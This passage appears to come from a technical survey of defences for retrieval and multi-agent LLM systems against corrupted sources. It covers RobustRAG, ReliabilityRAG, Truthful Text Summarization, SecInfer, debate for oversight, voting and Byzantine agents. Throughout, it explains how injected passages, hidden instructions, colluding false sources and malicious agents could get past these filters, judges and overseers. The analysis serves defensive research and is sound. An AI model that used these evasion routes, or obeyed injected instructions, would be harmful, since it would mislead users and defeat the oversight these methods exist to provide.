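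2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer doesn't raise its count.
3. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, in alphabetical order, without seeing any passage.

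The tests on short questions used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. Suppose someone asks for the highest mountain, all ten passages produce an answer, and one passage is corrupted. The threshold is then two. If "Everest" appears in seven of the nine honest answers and "Fuji" appears in none, the adversary can't remove "Everest" or add "Fuji". But if "Nepal" and "Sagarmatha" (the mountain's Nepali name) appear in one honest answer each, the adversary can decide whether each reaches two.

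That leaves four possible sets of keywords. To certify the question, a program runs the final rewrite on all four and records the worst answer. If the adversary controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many sets to check, so the program counts the question as uncertified. The certificate covers the final rewrite because the adversary can only choose among a limited number of inputs to it. Consensus sampling limits unsafe models in a similar way.

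The proof assumes that the same keywords always produce the same final text, but model services don't always do this, even at temperature zero. The method also needs enough useful passages. With five answers or fewer, the threshold falls to one or below, and a false keyword can pass without any honest support.

### Combining the sources one token at a time

Keywords lose much of the content of a longer text, so for such texts Xiang and colleagues use secure decoding aggregation, which combines the sources while the model is writing. At each step, the model reads each passage in a separate prompt, together with the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin $\eta$, the leading token goes into the answer. Otherwise the method uses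 the token that the model would predict with no passages.

A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, no matter how strongly it is worded. With $k'$ corrupted passages, the adversary can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most $k'$. The certificate starts from the gap in the totals from the honest passages alone. If $\eta$ is at least $k'$, there are three cases.

| Gap among the honest passages | Next token |
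|---|---|
| more than $\eta + k'$ | the leading token, whatever the adversary does |
| between $\eta - k'$ and $\eta + k'$ | the adversary can choose between the leading token and the model's own |
| less than $\eta - k'$ | the model's own token, whatever the adversary does |

With $\eta = 0$, which the researchers used for short answers, a gap of $k'$ or less could let the adversary insert any token, so certification fails. A large $\eta$ prevents this by making the method rely more on what the model already knows. With $\eta = 4$ and nine honest passages, the passages are certain to determine a token only when it leads by more than five.

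The certification program follows every possible continuation to the end and scores the worst complete answer. The certification covers the final text because no separate rewrite follows. However, some biographies had more than a thousand possible versions, and for a few results the researchers scored only a random 100 of them, so those results are estimates rather than guarantees. The method also needs access to token probabilities, while keyword counting needs only text.

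### What the certificate guarantees

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. In the last column, one of the ten is corrupted. A model judge scored the biographies from 0 to 100. The other figures are percentages of 100 questions.

| Task and rule | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
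| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, decoding with $\eta = 4$ | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

A certified accuracy of 34% means that on 34 of the 100 questions, nothing an adversary could write in one injected passage would make the answer wrong. Attacks may still fail on the other 66. In tests on RealtimeQA with prompt injection, keyword aggregation was right 64% of the time, compared with 1% for ordinary RAG. The adversary's chosen falsehood appeared in 12% of its answers, compared with 97% for ordinary RAG.

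RobustRAG's guarantee holds only for the certified questions. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later defence based on geometric consensus, overstates it by describing RobustRAG as formally proving that accurate responses are always returned. The guarantee also weakens as the adversary corrupts more passages, and disappears when five of the ten are corrupted. The certificate can be used to test a system in advance, but an overseer can't certify an answer in live use because the calculation needs uncorrupted passages and the correct answer.

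The protection lowers scores only slightly on short questions but can lower them a lot on longer texts. Without any passages, Mistral 7B scored 59.4 on the biographies, and ordinary RAG raised this to 78.4. Keyword aggregation scored 64.8, so it lost most of the benefit of having sources. Decoding kept more of that benefit with $\eta = 1$ (71.2) than with $\eta = 4$ (63.4). The loss was proportionally much smaller for Llama 2, which scored only 19.6 without passages.

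Isolation also makes it harder to combine facts from different passages, and these tests used only questions that could be answered from one passage. Putting three passages in each prompt eliminated Mistral's seven-point loss on RealtimeQA. But ten passages then form only four groups, so one corrupted passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers.

### Keeping the largest group of documents that agree

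Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that counting keywords or adding probabilities discards too much information. Their method also begins with a separate answer from each document, but uses these answers only to decide which documents to keep. A classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favor of documents the search engine ranked higher. The model writes the final answer from the full text of those documents.

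If the classifier made no mistakes, this procedure would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. For an imperfect classifier, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a corrupted document surviving shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that at most one document in five is corrupted and that the classifier's error rates stay below certain limits.

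One of these limits becomes stricter as the number of documents grows. The chance of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest answers must be below $\mu/m$, where $m$ is the number of honest documents and $\mu$ is less than one half. The error rate must therefore be below 6.25% with eight honest documents and below 0.625% with 80. A classifier with a fixed error rate fails this condition once there are enough honest documents, even though the theorem is strongest for large pools.

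The theorem also assumes that corrupted answers usually contradict honest ones. This is reasonable if the adversary wants to replace the recommended product with another, but less so if the adversary adds a false detail that no honest document mentions, since that detail doesn't contradict the honest answers.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines subsets of passages instead. By default, it retrieves eight passages, samples subsets of three, and merges the subsets' numerical representations into one. For models that don't expose their internal representations, another model turns the merged representation back into text. A model then writes the answer freely, and a bound on the merged representation alone would not cover that step.

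Sampling subsets of passages can spread corruption as well as dilute it. If one of eight passages is corrupted, it appears in 37.5% of all possible subsets of three. If two are corrupted, at least one appears in 64% of them. A merging rule that needs most subsets to be uncorrupted would therefore tolerate one corrupted passage but not two, even though the other six passages would be uncorrupted.

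### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Truthful Text Summarization tries to make honesty the best way for a source to appear in the answer. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed it for search engines, where website owners want AI-written summaries to include their pages. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the sources at random into two groups and have a model draft a summary from each group.
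2. Split each draft into separate claims.
3. For each source, have a model decide whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim from the other group's draft. A source's own text therefore can't influence the claims used to judge it.
4. Score the sources by how their positions compare, and drop those below a threshold.
5. Write a new summary from the full text of the remaining sources.

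The score comes from peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for informative reports when nobody can check the truth. For two sources, the score is the rate at which they take the same position on the same claim, minus the rate at which their positions match on two different claims. The subtraction removes the credit a source would get for supporting or contradicting everything.

Suppose half the claims are true, and sources A and B each address every claim and judge 90% of all claims correctly, with independent errors. B reports honestly.

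| What A reports | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest view | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| The opposite on a quarter of claims | 66% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Support for every claim | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite on every claim | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |

A does best by reporting honestly. More generally, the expected score for sources $i$ and $j$ is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\eta_i\eta_j,$$

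where $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true and $\alpha$ is the share that a source addresses. Here $\eta$ measures how much more likely a source is to support a true claim than a false one. In the example, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for both sources. Lying lowers a source's own $\eta$, and a source that ignores the facts has an $\eta$ of zero.

The main theorem assumes that, for each source, the benefit of being included outweighs the effort of researching the facts. If the threshold is positive but below an honest source's expected score, then as the number of claims grows, a source that does honest research is almost certain to be included, while one that ignores the facts almost never is. In the limit, no other strategy does better than honesty, and a stricter threshold makes honesty strictly better than any strategy that lies on more than a chosen share of claims.

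The published proof needs many claims to give a useful guarantee. With a threshold of 0.16 in the two-source example, it needs about 530 claims to guarantee that an honest source is dropped at most 5% of the time. In the experiments, honest sources scored about 0.10 against a threshold of 0.06, and the same guarantee would require more than 8,000 claims. The bound is probably very loose, since the method separated sources well in practice.

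### Results with two false sources in seven

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news, drugs and sports records. Each question had five accurate sources, four detailed and one short, and two sources that promoted a wrong answer. One of these two also contained instructions aimed at the summarizing model. Precision is the share of statements in the final summary that a reference text supports.

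| Method | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, right answers | ClashEval, precision | ClashEval, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain synthesis | 40.8% | 25.1% | 49.3% | 15.6% |
| Synthesis with an instruction to keep majority claims | 43.4% | 27.5% | 58.7% | 30.2% |
| Vote on the claims in a draft, then rewrite | 50.1% | 38.6% | 63.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 76.1% | 72.3% | 86.2% | 77.1% |

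Plain synthesis was usually wrong even though five of the seven sources were right. Voting on claims helped less than one might expect, probably because the claims came from a draft that the false sources had already influenced. Voting can remove false claims from such a draft but can't restore true ones that were left out.

The four detailed sources were paraphrases of one reference text, which made their agreement easy to detect. A smaller test used real web pages for 43 questions, with hidden instructions added to one inaccurate page per question. The method answered correctly 65.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for plain synthesis. It scored the page with hidden instructions far below the accurate ones, but the other deceptive source averaged 0.047, just below the lowest-scoring accurate source at 0.049.

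### Coordinated sources

Another experiment added four sources that contradicted every claim and outnumbered the truthful ones. A scoring rule based on majorities gave these four the highest scores, and summaries written from the sources it chose were right 9.5% of the time. Peer prediction scored the four near zero because their answers matched as often on different claims as on the same claim. Summaries written from the sources it chose were right 74.2% of the time.

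The four sources still affected the result by lowering the other sources' averages. Truthful sources scored about 0.03 in this test, down from about 0.10 in the main one. The researchers used a threshold of 0.01 here, but the earlier threshold of 0.06 would have dropped the average truthful source. An overseer who fixed the threshold before the attack could therefore have lost the honest sources.

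The test also didn't cover a group of sources that repeat the same false story. Suppose five sources address every claim, and half the claims are true. Three sources are honest and 80% accurate. The other two repeat an invented story that supports half the claims, regardless of which are true. These two always match each other on the same claim and match half the time on different claims, so their score with each other is 0.5. Each scores 0 with the honest sources, so its average over its four peers is 0.125. Each pair of honest sources scores only 0.18, so each honest source averages 0.09. The two corrupted sources rank highest even though they are a minority.

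The theorem rules this out by assuming that sources make their errors independently. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but that might miss the same lie told in different words. The theorem also assumes that sources are informative on average. If A and B both always reported the opposite of what they believed, they would still match 82% of the time and score 0.32, the same as two honest sources.

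A careful adversary might be able to manipulate the answer without colluding with another source. If a source would score 0.10 by being honest and the threshold is 0.06, it could reverse its position on about a fifth of the claims before its expected score fell to the threshold. It could lie only about the claims that matter to the adversary and be accurate on the rest. The incentive theorem doesn't rule this out, because the adversary wants to change the answer, not just have the source included.

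### Filtering without isolating the sources

Two other methods generate several responses and filter out the bad ones, but don't isolate untrusted text first. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defends against prompt injection by sampling five responses to the same prompt, with any malicious instructions left in. It varies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) so that the model approaches the task in different ways.

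SecInfer then selects the response that best fits the user's intended task. If the task has a fixed list of answers, it discards responses outside the list and takes a majority vote. For other tasks, it groups responses by meaning, takes the most central one from each group, and has a judge model choose among them or reject them all. SecInfer selects an existing response instead of writing a new one, so there is no final rewrite to attack.

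With Llama 3.1 8B and no defence, a strong hand-written attack succeeded 54% to 87% of the time, depending on the task. The rate was 34% to 45% with a plain majority vote, 6% to 21% with best-of-N, and 0% with SecInfer. In one experiment, SecInfer, which checks whether a response fits the task, found the only correct response when the other four followed the attacker, a case in which a majority vote would fail.

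This works when the attacker wants the model to do something other than its task, such as send the user to a malicious website. It doesn't help much when a false answer still fits the task. When the attacker wanted the model to misclassify the sentiment of a review, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without SecInfer and 79% with it. Most of the corrupted samples in the code review example would be of this kind, since "safe" is a valid answer to the overseer's question.

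An attacker can also stop a system from giving a useful answer without making it give a specific false one. Against an attacker who knew the system prompts, SecInfer kept the attack success rate at 6% or less, but its scores on the intended tasks fell from 0.29–0.86 to 0.01–0.12. Liu and colleagues provide experimental results for SecInfer but no certified guarantee.

Scalable Consistency Ensembles filter responses by agreement before merging them. In *SCE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew five responses each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They gave all 15 to GPT-3.5 in one prompt and had it count how many of the others matched each response in meaning. A model then merged the responses with the highest counts.

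The ensemble answered 77.2% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, compared with 70.8% for the best single model with five samples. On questions about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, it scored 24.0%, below the 31.0% that GPT-3.5 reached alone with five samples. The right answer was always no, but GPT-4 and PaLM 2 usually answered yes and outvoted GPT-3.5.

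All the models were honest in these tests, and neither the filter nor the merge has a guarantee. Using one prompt saves a lot of computation, because comparing the 15 responses in pairs would take 105 prompts. But in a single prompt, a corrupted response could influence every comparison, while with separate prompts it would appear in only 14 of the 105.

### Whether the guarantee reaches the final answer

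| Method | What the last step reads | Does a guarantee cover the last step? |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | keywords with enough support | yes, on certified questions |
| RobustRAG, decoding | each passage in a separate prompt | yes, on certified questions |
| ReliabilityRAG | full text of the documents it keeps | no, only the choice of documents |
| Truthful Text Summarization | full text of the sources it keeps | no, only the sources' incentives and inclusion |
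| SecInfer | sampled responses, from which it selects one | no guarantee at any step |
| Scalable Consistency Ensembles | the responses with the most agreement | no guarantee at any step |

Isolation prevents a source's text from directly influencing the synthesizer, but a final rewrite can undo this if it uses the full documents. An adversary could write a page that produces the usual answer when a model processes it alone, but contains an instruction that applies only when several documents appear together. The contradiction test in ReliabilityRAG compares the separate answers, so it would have no basis for rejecting the page. Truthful Text Summarization could also miss the instruction, because it scores a source's positions on claims rather than everything in its text.

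RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this by never showing the passages to the final model. An overseer could adapt the idea for longer answers by passing on only short, separate claims that enough sources support, instead of documents. The final model could still distort the claims, but it would not see long text from any source.

Honest sources that know something the others don't are at a disadvantage, like the three honest agents in the code review example. Truthful Text Summarization doesn't penalize a source for adding a claim that contradicts no other source, so a defect that only one agent reported could reach the final answer. A false claim that contradicts no other source could also reach it if its source passed the filter.

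## Debate: judging between answers or writing a joint one

RobustRAG protects an answer by keeping the sources separate, whereas debate lets contributors read and attack one another's answers in the hope that criticism will expose the false ones.

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In debate for oversight, two models argue before a judge, who decides which won. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote, a judge or a written synthesis produces the final answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers expect the models to converge on a common answer, some don't require it, and others put a judge in charge, though most systems end with a vote.

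### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. After training, an agent can answer without a debate.

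The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stays on a single line of argument until one agent has no reply. An agent that changes its answer along the way loses, so if Alice switched to Hawaii, Bob should win.

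Another of their examples, counting primes, shows how a weak judge can settle a question beyond its own ability. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If a dishonest agent says 170, it must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false, because the true counts, 95 and 73, add up to 168. The honest agent points to a half with a false count, and the dishonest agent splits that half again. After about ten steps they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and doubling the range adds only one step. The judge only has to add the counts and check that one number.

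Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect play and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single agent's answer can handle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify. But the honest agent in a debate might need an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many.

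### What a compromise would lose

The debate game is a form of selection, because the agents fix their answers before arguing and the judge can only pick a winner. If the judge could write a new answer instead, it might average the two. In the prime-number example, that would give 169, which is wrong even though one agent had the right answer and could prove it.

A joint answer would also change the agents' incentives. When the judge has to choose, an agent gains nothing from a lie that the judge sees through. If the judge instead tends to settle between the two positions, every lie moves the result a little and a bigger lie moves it further, just as an expert can shift an average by exaggerating. The agents would also have criticized only each other's answers, so nobody would challenge an error that the judge introduced while writing the compromise.

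Forcing the judge to choose one answer is a problem when both are partly right. In the code review example, a judge might have to choose between two honest reports that each name a different real defect. But the agents can combine the findings themselves. One can open by listing every defect, and the other can then attack any item on the list. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, where one agent summarizes the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary, though they aren't sure that it works in general. An agent can also answer that nobody can settle the question, and the judge should reward this if the agent defends it successfully.

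A joint answer is therefore compatible with the honesty argument if an agent states it before the debate begins and the opponent has a reason to attack it. Neither condition holds if the judge writes the joint answer after the debate.

The argument can fail even when the judge only chooses between answers. If a false answer matches what the judge already believes, the honest agent may be unable to change the judge's mind. Both agents can also give the same answer, so debate doesn't protect against a shared mistake that neither notices.

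### Experiments with judges who have to choose

The largest early test, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used models as judges. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The test covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer. Unlike in the original game, the researchers assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend the wrong one.

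The researchers compared debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article that the judge can't read | more accurate | more accurate, except with the weakest judge |
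| Questions without an article | more accurate | small gain or none; less accurate when the judge was as strong as the debaters or very weak |
| Questions with images | more accurate | no significant difference |

When the judge could read the article, answering directly was more accurate than any debate. Longer debates didn't help, nor did choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each argument. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate.

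Kenton and colleagues also tested cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. These cases are more relevant to an overseer, who rarely knows which answer is wrong. The model's choice was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the model argued alone as a consultant, the judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge was somewhat less accurate when the model was right but much better at noticing when it was wrong.

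Average accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, is correct 80% of the time and catches a tenth of its errors. A judge who accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones is also correct about 80% of the time, but catches four times as many errors. (The acceptance rates are invented.)

These debaters had no training in the game, and their general training in honesty may have made them poor liars. The evidence comparing debate with consultancy has changed little since. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 for debate's advantage. It adds that when people played the consultant, many of the judge's errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

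More recent tests use a judge to end a multi-agent debate. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had two models discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with or without a judge (Qwen3 32B) that had to pick one debater's answer. The last column covers disagreements in which one debater had the right answer.

| Test and debaters | Better debater alone | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge | Judge picks a wrong answer |
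|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 45.8% |
| MMLU Pro, two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 36.8% |
| MMLU Pro, Qwen and Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 41.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.7% | 41.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen and Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% | 35.5% |

The judge improved every pair's score, but these judges were not very good at telling who had won, given that a coin toss between a right and a wrong answer would fail 50% of the time. With three debaters, the judge raised scores by less, about one point on average.

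### Voting with and without a discussion

Agents that read one another's answers before voting might correct mistakes and so improve the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They gave five copies of a model the same questions from seven tests. In one version of the debate, all the agents revised their answers and then voted. In another, a form of synthesis, a central agent read the others' answers and wrote the update in each round. The table shows average accuracy.

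| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Central agent writes the update, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent writes the update, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The immediate vote did best on average, and synthesis by a central agent did worse than a single agent. With Qwen, much of this difference came from simple arithmetic, where the immediate vote was right 99% of the time, the vote after two rounds of discussion 76%, and the central agent 43%. Without that test, the two votes were about equal for Qwen, at 73%, while the immediate vote still led by 2.5 points for Llama. The central agent slightly beat the immediate vote when Qwen answered medical and commonsense questions. Model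 size explains only part of the central agent's weakness, since with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it was right on 80% to 83% of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.3% for the vote.

Choi and colleagues explain why discussion helps so little with a model of how agents learn from one another. Each agent starts with some imaginary votes for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the votes. Let $S$ be the total number of votes and $p$ the share for the correct answer. After reading $n$ answers, the agent adds one vote for each. If the agents it reads are also right with average probability $p$, it can expect $np$ of those answers to be correct, so the expected new share is

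$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S+n} = p.$$

For example, suppose an agent with six of its ten votes on the correct answer reads five answers. If four are correct, its share of correct votes rises to 67%, and if two are, it falls to 53%, but its expected share is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

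The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, although exchanging reasons is the point of a debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and let judge models debate, because a majority vote can fail even when some judges are right.

### Why a vote after a discussion is worth less

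The martingale result concerns the average agent, not the majority vote. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they instead talk first and all adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, each agent is still right 60% of the time, as the martingale result implies. But the majority is then right only 60% of the time too, because all five votes are the same.

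Models share errors from training, which already makes their votes less independent, and discussion reduces that independence further by letting them influence one another. A single persuasive text can then affect every vote, so a final vote can have the main weakness of synthesis even though it is a simple count.

In the same model, suppose one corrupted agent always gives the wrong answer and never listens, while four honest agents start with six of ten votes on the correct answer. On average, the honest agents' chance of answering correctly falls from 60% to 56% after one round and to 48% after five. In an immediate vote, the corrupted agent would control one vote out of five, but in a discussion it also influences the honest agents' votes by speaking in every round. Honest agents in Mixture-of-Agents similarly passed on deceptive agents' false claims.

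Real models may also give in to other debaters too easily. Yao and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that an agent agrees with others at the expense of its task. They measured how often each debater abandoned a right answer during a disagreement, and had GPT-5-mini rate how much that debater echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. The correlation between the two measures was 0.90, although this doesn't show that the echoing caused the errors.

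They then instructed the debaters to be more or less agreeable, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA over 45 combinations, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1% over 81 combinations. Mixed pairs often did well, but none of these combinations reached the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone.

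### Pushing the discussion toward the truth

A discussion can raise accuracy if correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which an agent that found the right answer never changed it. Average accuracy with Qwen rose above 82%, but this version requires knowing the right answer. Their practical versions relied instead on the majority answer from the previous round, for example by having each agent adopt it 30% of the time. After two rounds these scored about 76%, better than an ordinary discussion but slightly below the immediate vote.

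Later work looks for a better signal:

- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident answers, and proves that an agent's expected belief in the truth then rises, provided that confidence goes with correctness.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticize the answers they read. Their beliefs then drift toward the truth if the criticism favors it on average.
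- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) has one leader keep control of the answer while the other agents send it critiques.

All three depend on a signal that an adversary could imitate. Suppose 60% of the answers are right. If right answers get 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones, they make up 69% of the total weight. If the agents with wrong answers claim more confidence and get 1.5 times the weight instead, the share of the right answers falls to 50%. Using a leader also brings back the problem of the central agent, because the whole result depends on one model.

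### When the outvoted agent is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a vote discards the correct answer. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and discussed them for two rounds. Afterward they were split two to one on 686, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of those, about one in four. The vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and a perfect selector would have been right on 84.3%.

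To close some of this gap, they trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn the vote. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, how often it introduced new arguments, and whether members of the majority changed sides without giving a reason. This is still selection, because the classifier can only choose between the majority's answer and the dissenter's.

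Overturning a correct vote costs as much as correcting a wrong one gains. The researchers therefore measured

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{correct reversals} - \text{wrong reversals}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

The classifier was right in 81.2% of the reversals that counted and produced a net gain on all six tests. A language model that read the same debates and ruled on them itself restored more correct minority answers, but it overturned so many correct votes that it did worse than leaving the vote alone. He et al. argue that a judge model shares the debaters' blind spots, while a classifier that looks at behavior doesn't. But the classifier also depends partly on a model's judgment, since eight of its 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. It also needs past debates with known answers, and it used a different threshold for overturning a vote on each test.

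All three agents were honest. An adversary who knew the features could dissent, hold firm and keep adding "evidence", and might win with one vote out of three. Under a plain majority vote, the adversary would lose if the other two agents agreed.

### When a third model writes the result

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) split the work among three roles. A Constructor argues for a position, an Auditor looks for errors in the argument, and a Synthesizer reads the exchange and produces the final answer. In essay grading, neither debater may assign a final score, so the Synthesizer has no complete answer to select and must produce its own. In the debate game, by contrast, both answers are fixed before the argument begins.

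The study tests whether a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its own words, reveals bad reasoning. In essay grading, confidence tracked the quality of the reasoning (as rated by another model) about twice as closely for the Constructor as for the Auditor. Confidence detected serious failures with a score of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Synthesizer that relied on this confidence would therefore have more trouble recognizing a bad objection than a bad proposal.

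Keramati and colleagues leave the Synthesizer out of this analysis. They compare only its final output with the correct answer, which doesn't show whether the Synthesizer took a valid objection into account.

### Faulty agents that talk to one another

An adversary can also try to prevent agents from reaching any answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. Each honest agent started with its own number, and any of these starting numbers was an acceptable answer. Even without an adversary, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3 14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3 8B in 15.8%. Merely warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

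The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest copies of the larger model. These are called Byzantine agents, a computer science term for participants that may behave in any way. Even one made agreement much rarer. The honest agents almost never settled on a bad number, but they usually ran out of time. An overseer who collects all the numbers can avoid this by taking the median, which requires no discussion and tolerates four malicious agents out of twelve.

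Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, keep the discussion but let agents ignore some of the answers they receive. In each round, an agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own and revises its answer using the rest. The baseline, CP-WBFT, weights each answer by the confidence its agent reports. The malicious agents gave poor answers and always reported full confidence.

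In the table, every agent reads all the others, with $F = 3$ and six rounds. The last two columns show how often the majority of the honest agents was right at the end.

| Test | Honest and malicious agents | Strong agents at the start | Reported confidence | Filter and refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 malicious | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 malicious | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
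| AIME 2025 | 4 strong, 2 weak, 1 malicious | 74% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 4 strong, 3 malicious | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

The filter did far better than the baseline, but the attack targeted the baseline's exact weakness. The last row also shows that discussion lowered accuracy. The four strong agents, all GPT-5.6 Sol, solved every HMMT problem before the discussion, and four votes out of seven are a majority. An immediate vote would therefore have scored 100%, compared with 93.3% after six rounds of filtered discussion and 10% with the baseline.

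The filter guarantees that if at most $F$ of the answers an agent receives are unreliable, every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable one. But the agent's own model gives the scores, so a false answer written to score highly with that model would pass. The malicious agents in these tests reused answers from a weak model, so the tests didn't cover this attack.

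### Reputation that can fall during an attack

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each agent by its past record, as earlier reputation systems do, but also checks its current answer. This is meant to stop agents that behave well to earn trust and then lie. MiniRep scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by a small verifier model's assessment. It lowers the weight of suspicious answers, limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, and selects seven of ten agents to decide the result. The method requires information about which agents share a model, but not the correct answers.

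Three of the ten agents were malicious. The researchers compared MiniRep with seven baselines, including a plain majority vote, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. For each dataset, they tried 112 combinations of attack, agents and corrupted positions.

| Test | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
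| Programming (HumanEval Pro) | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotion labels, exact match (GoEmotions) | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

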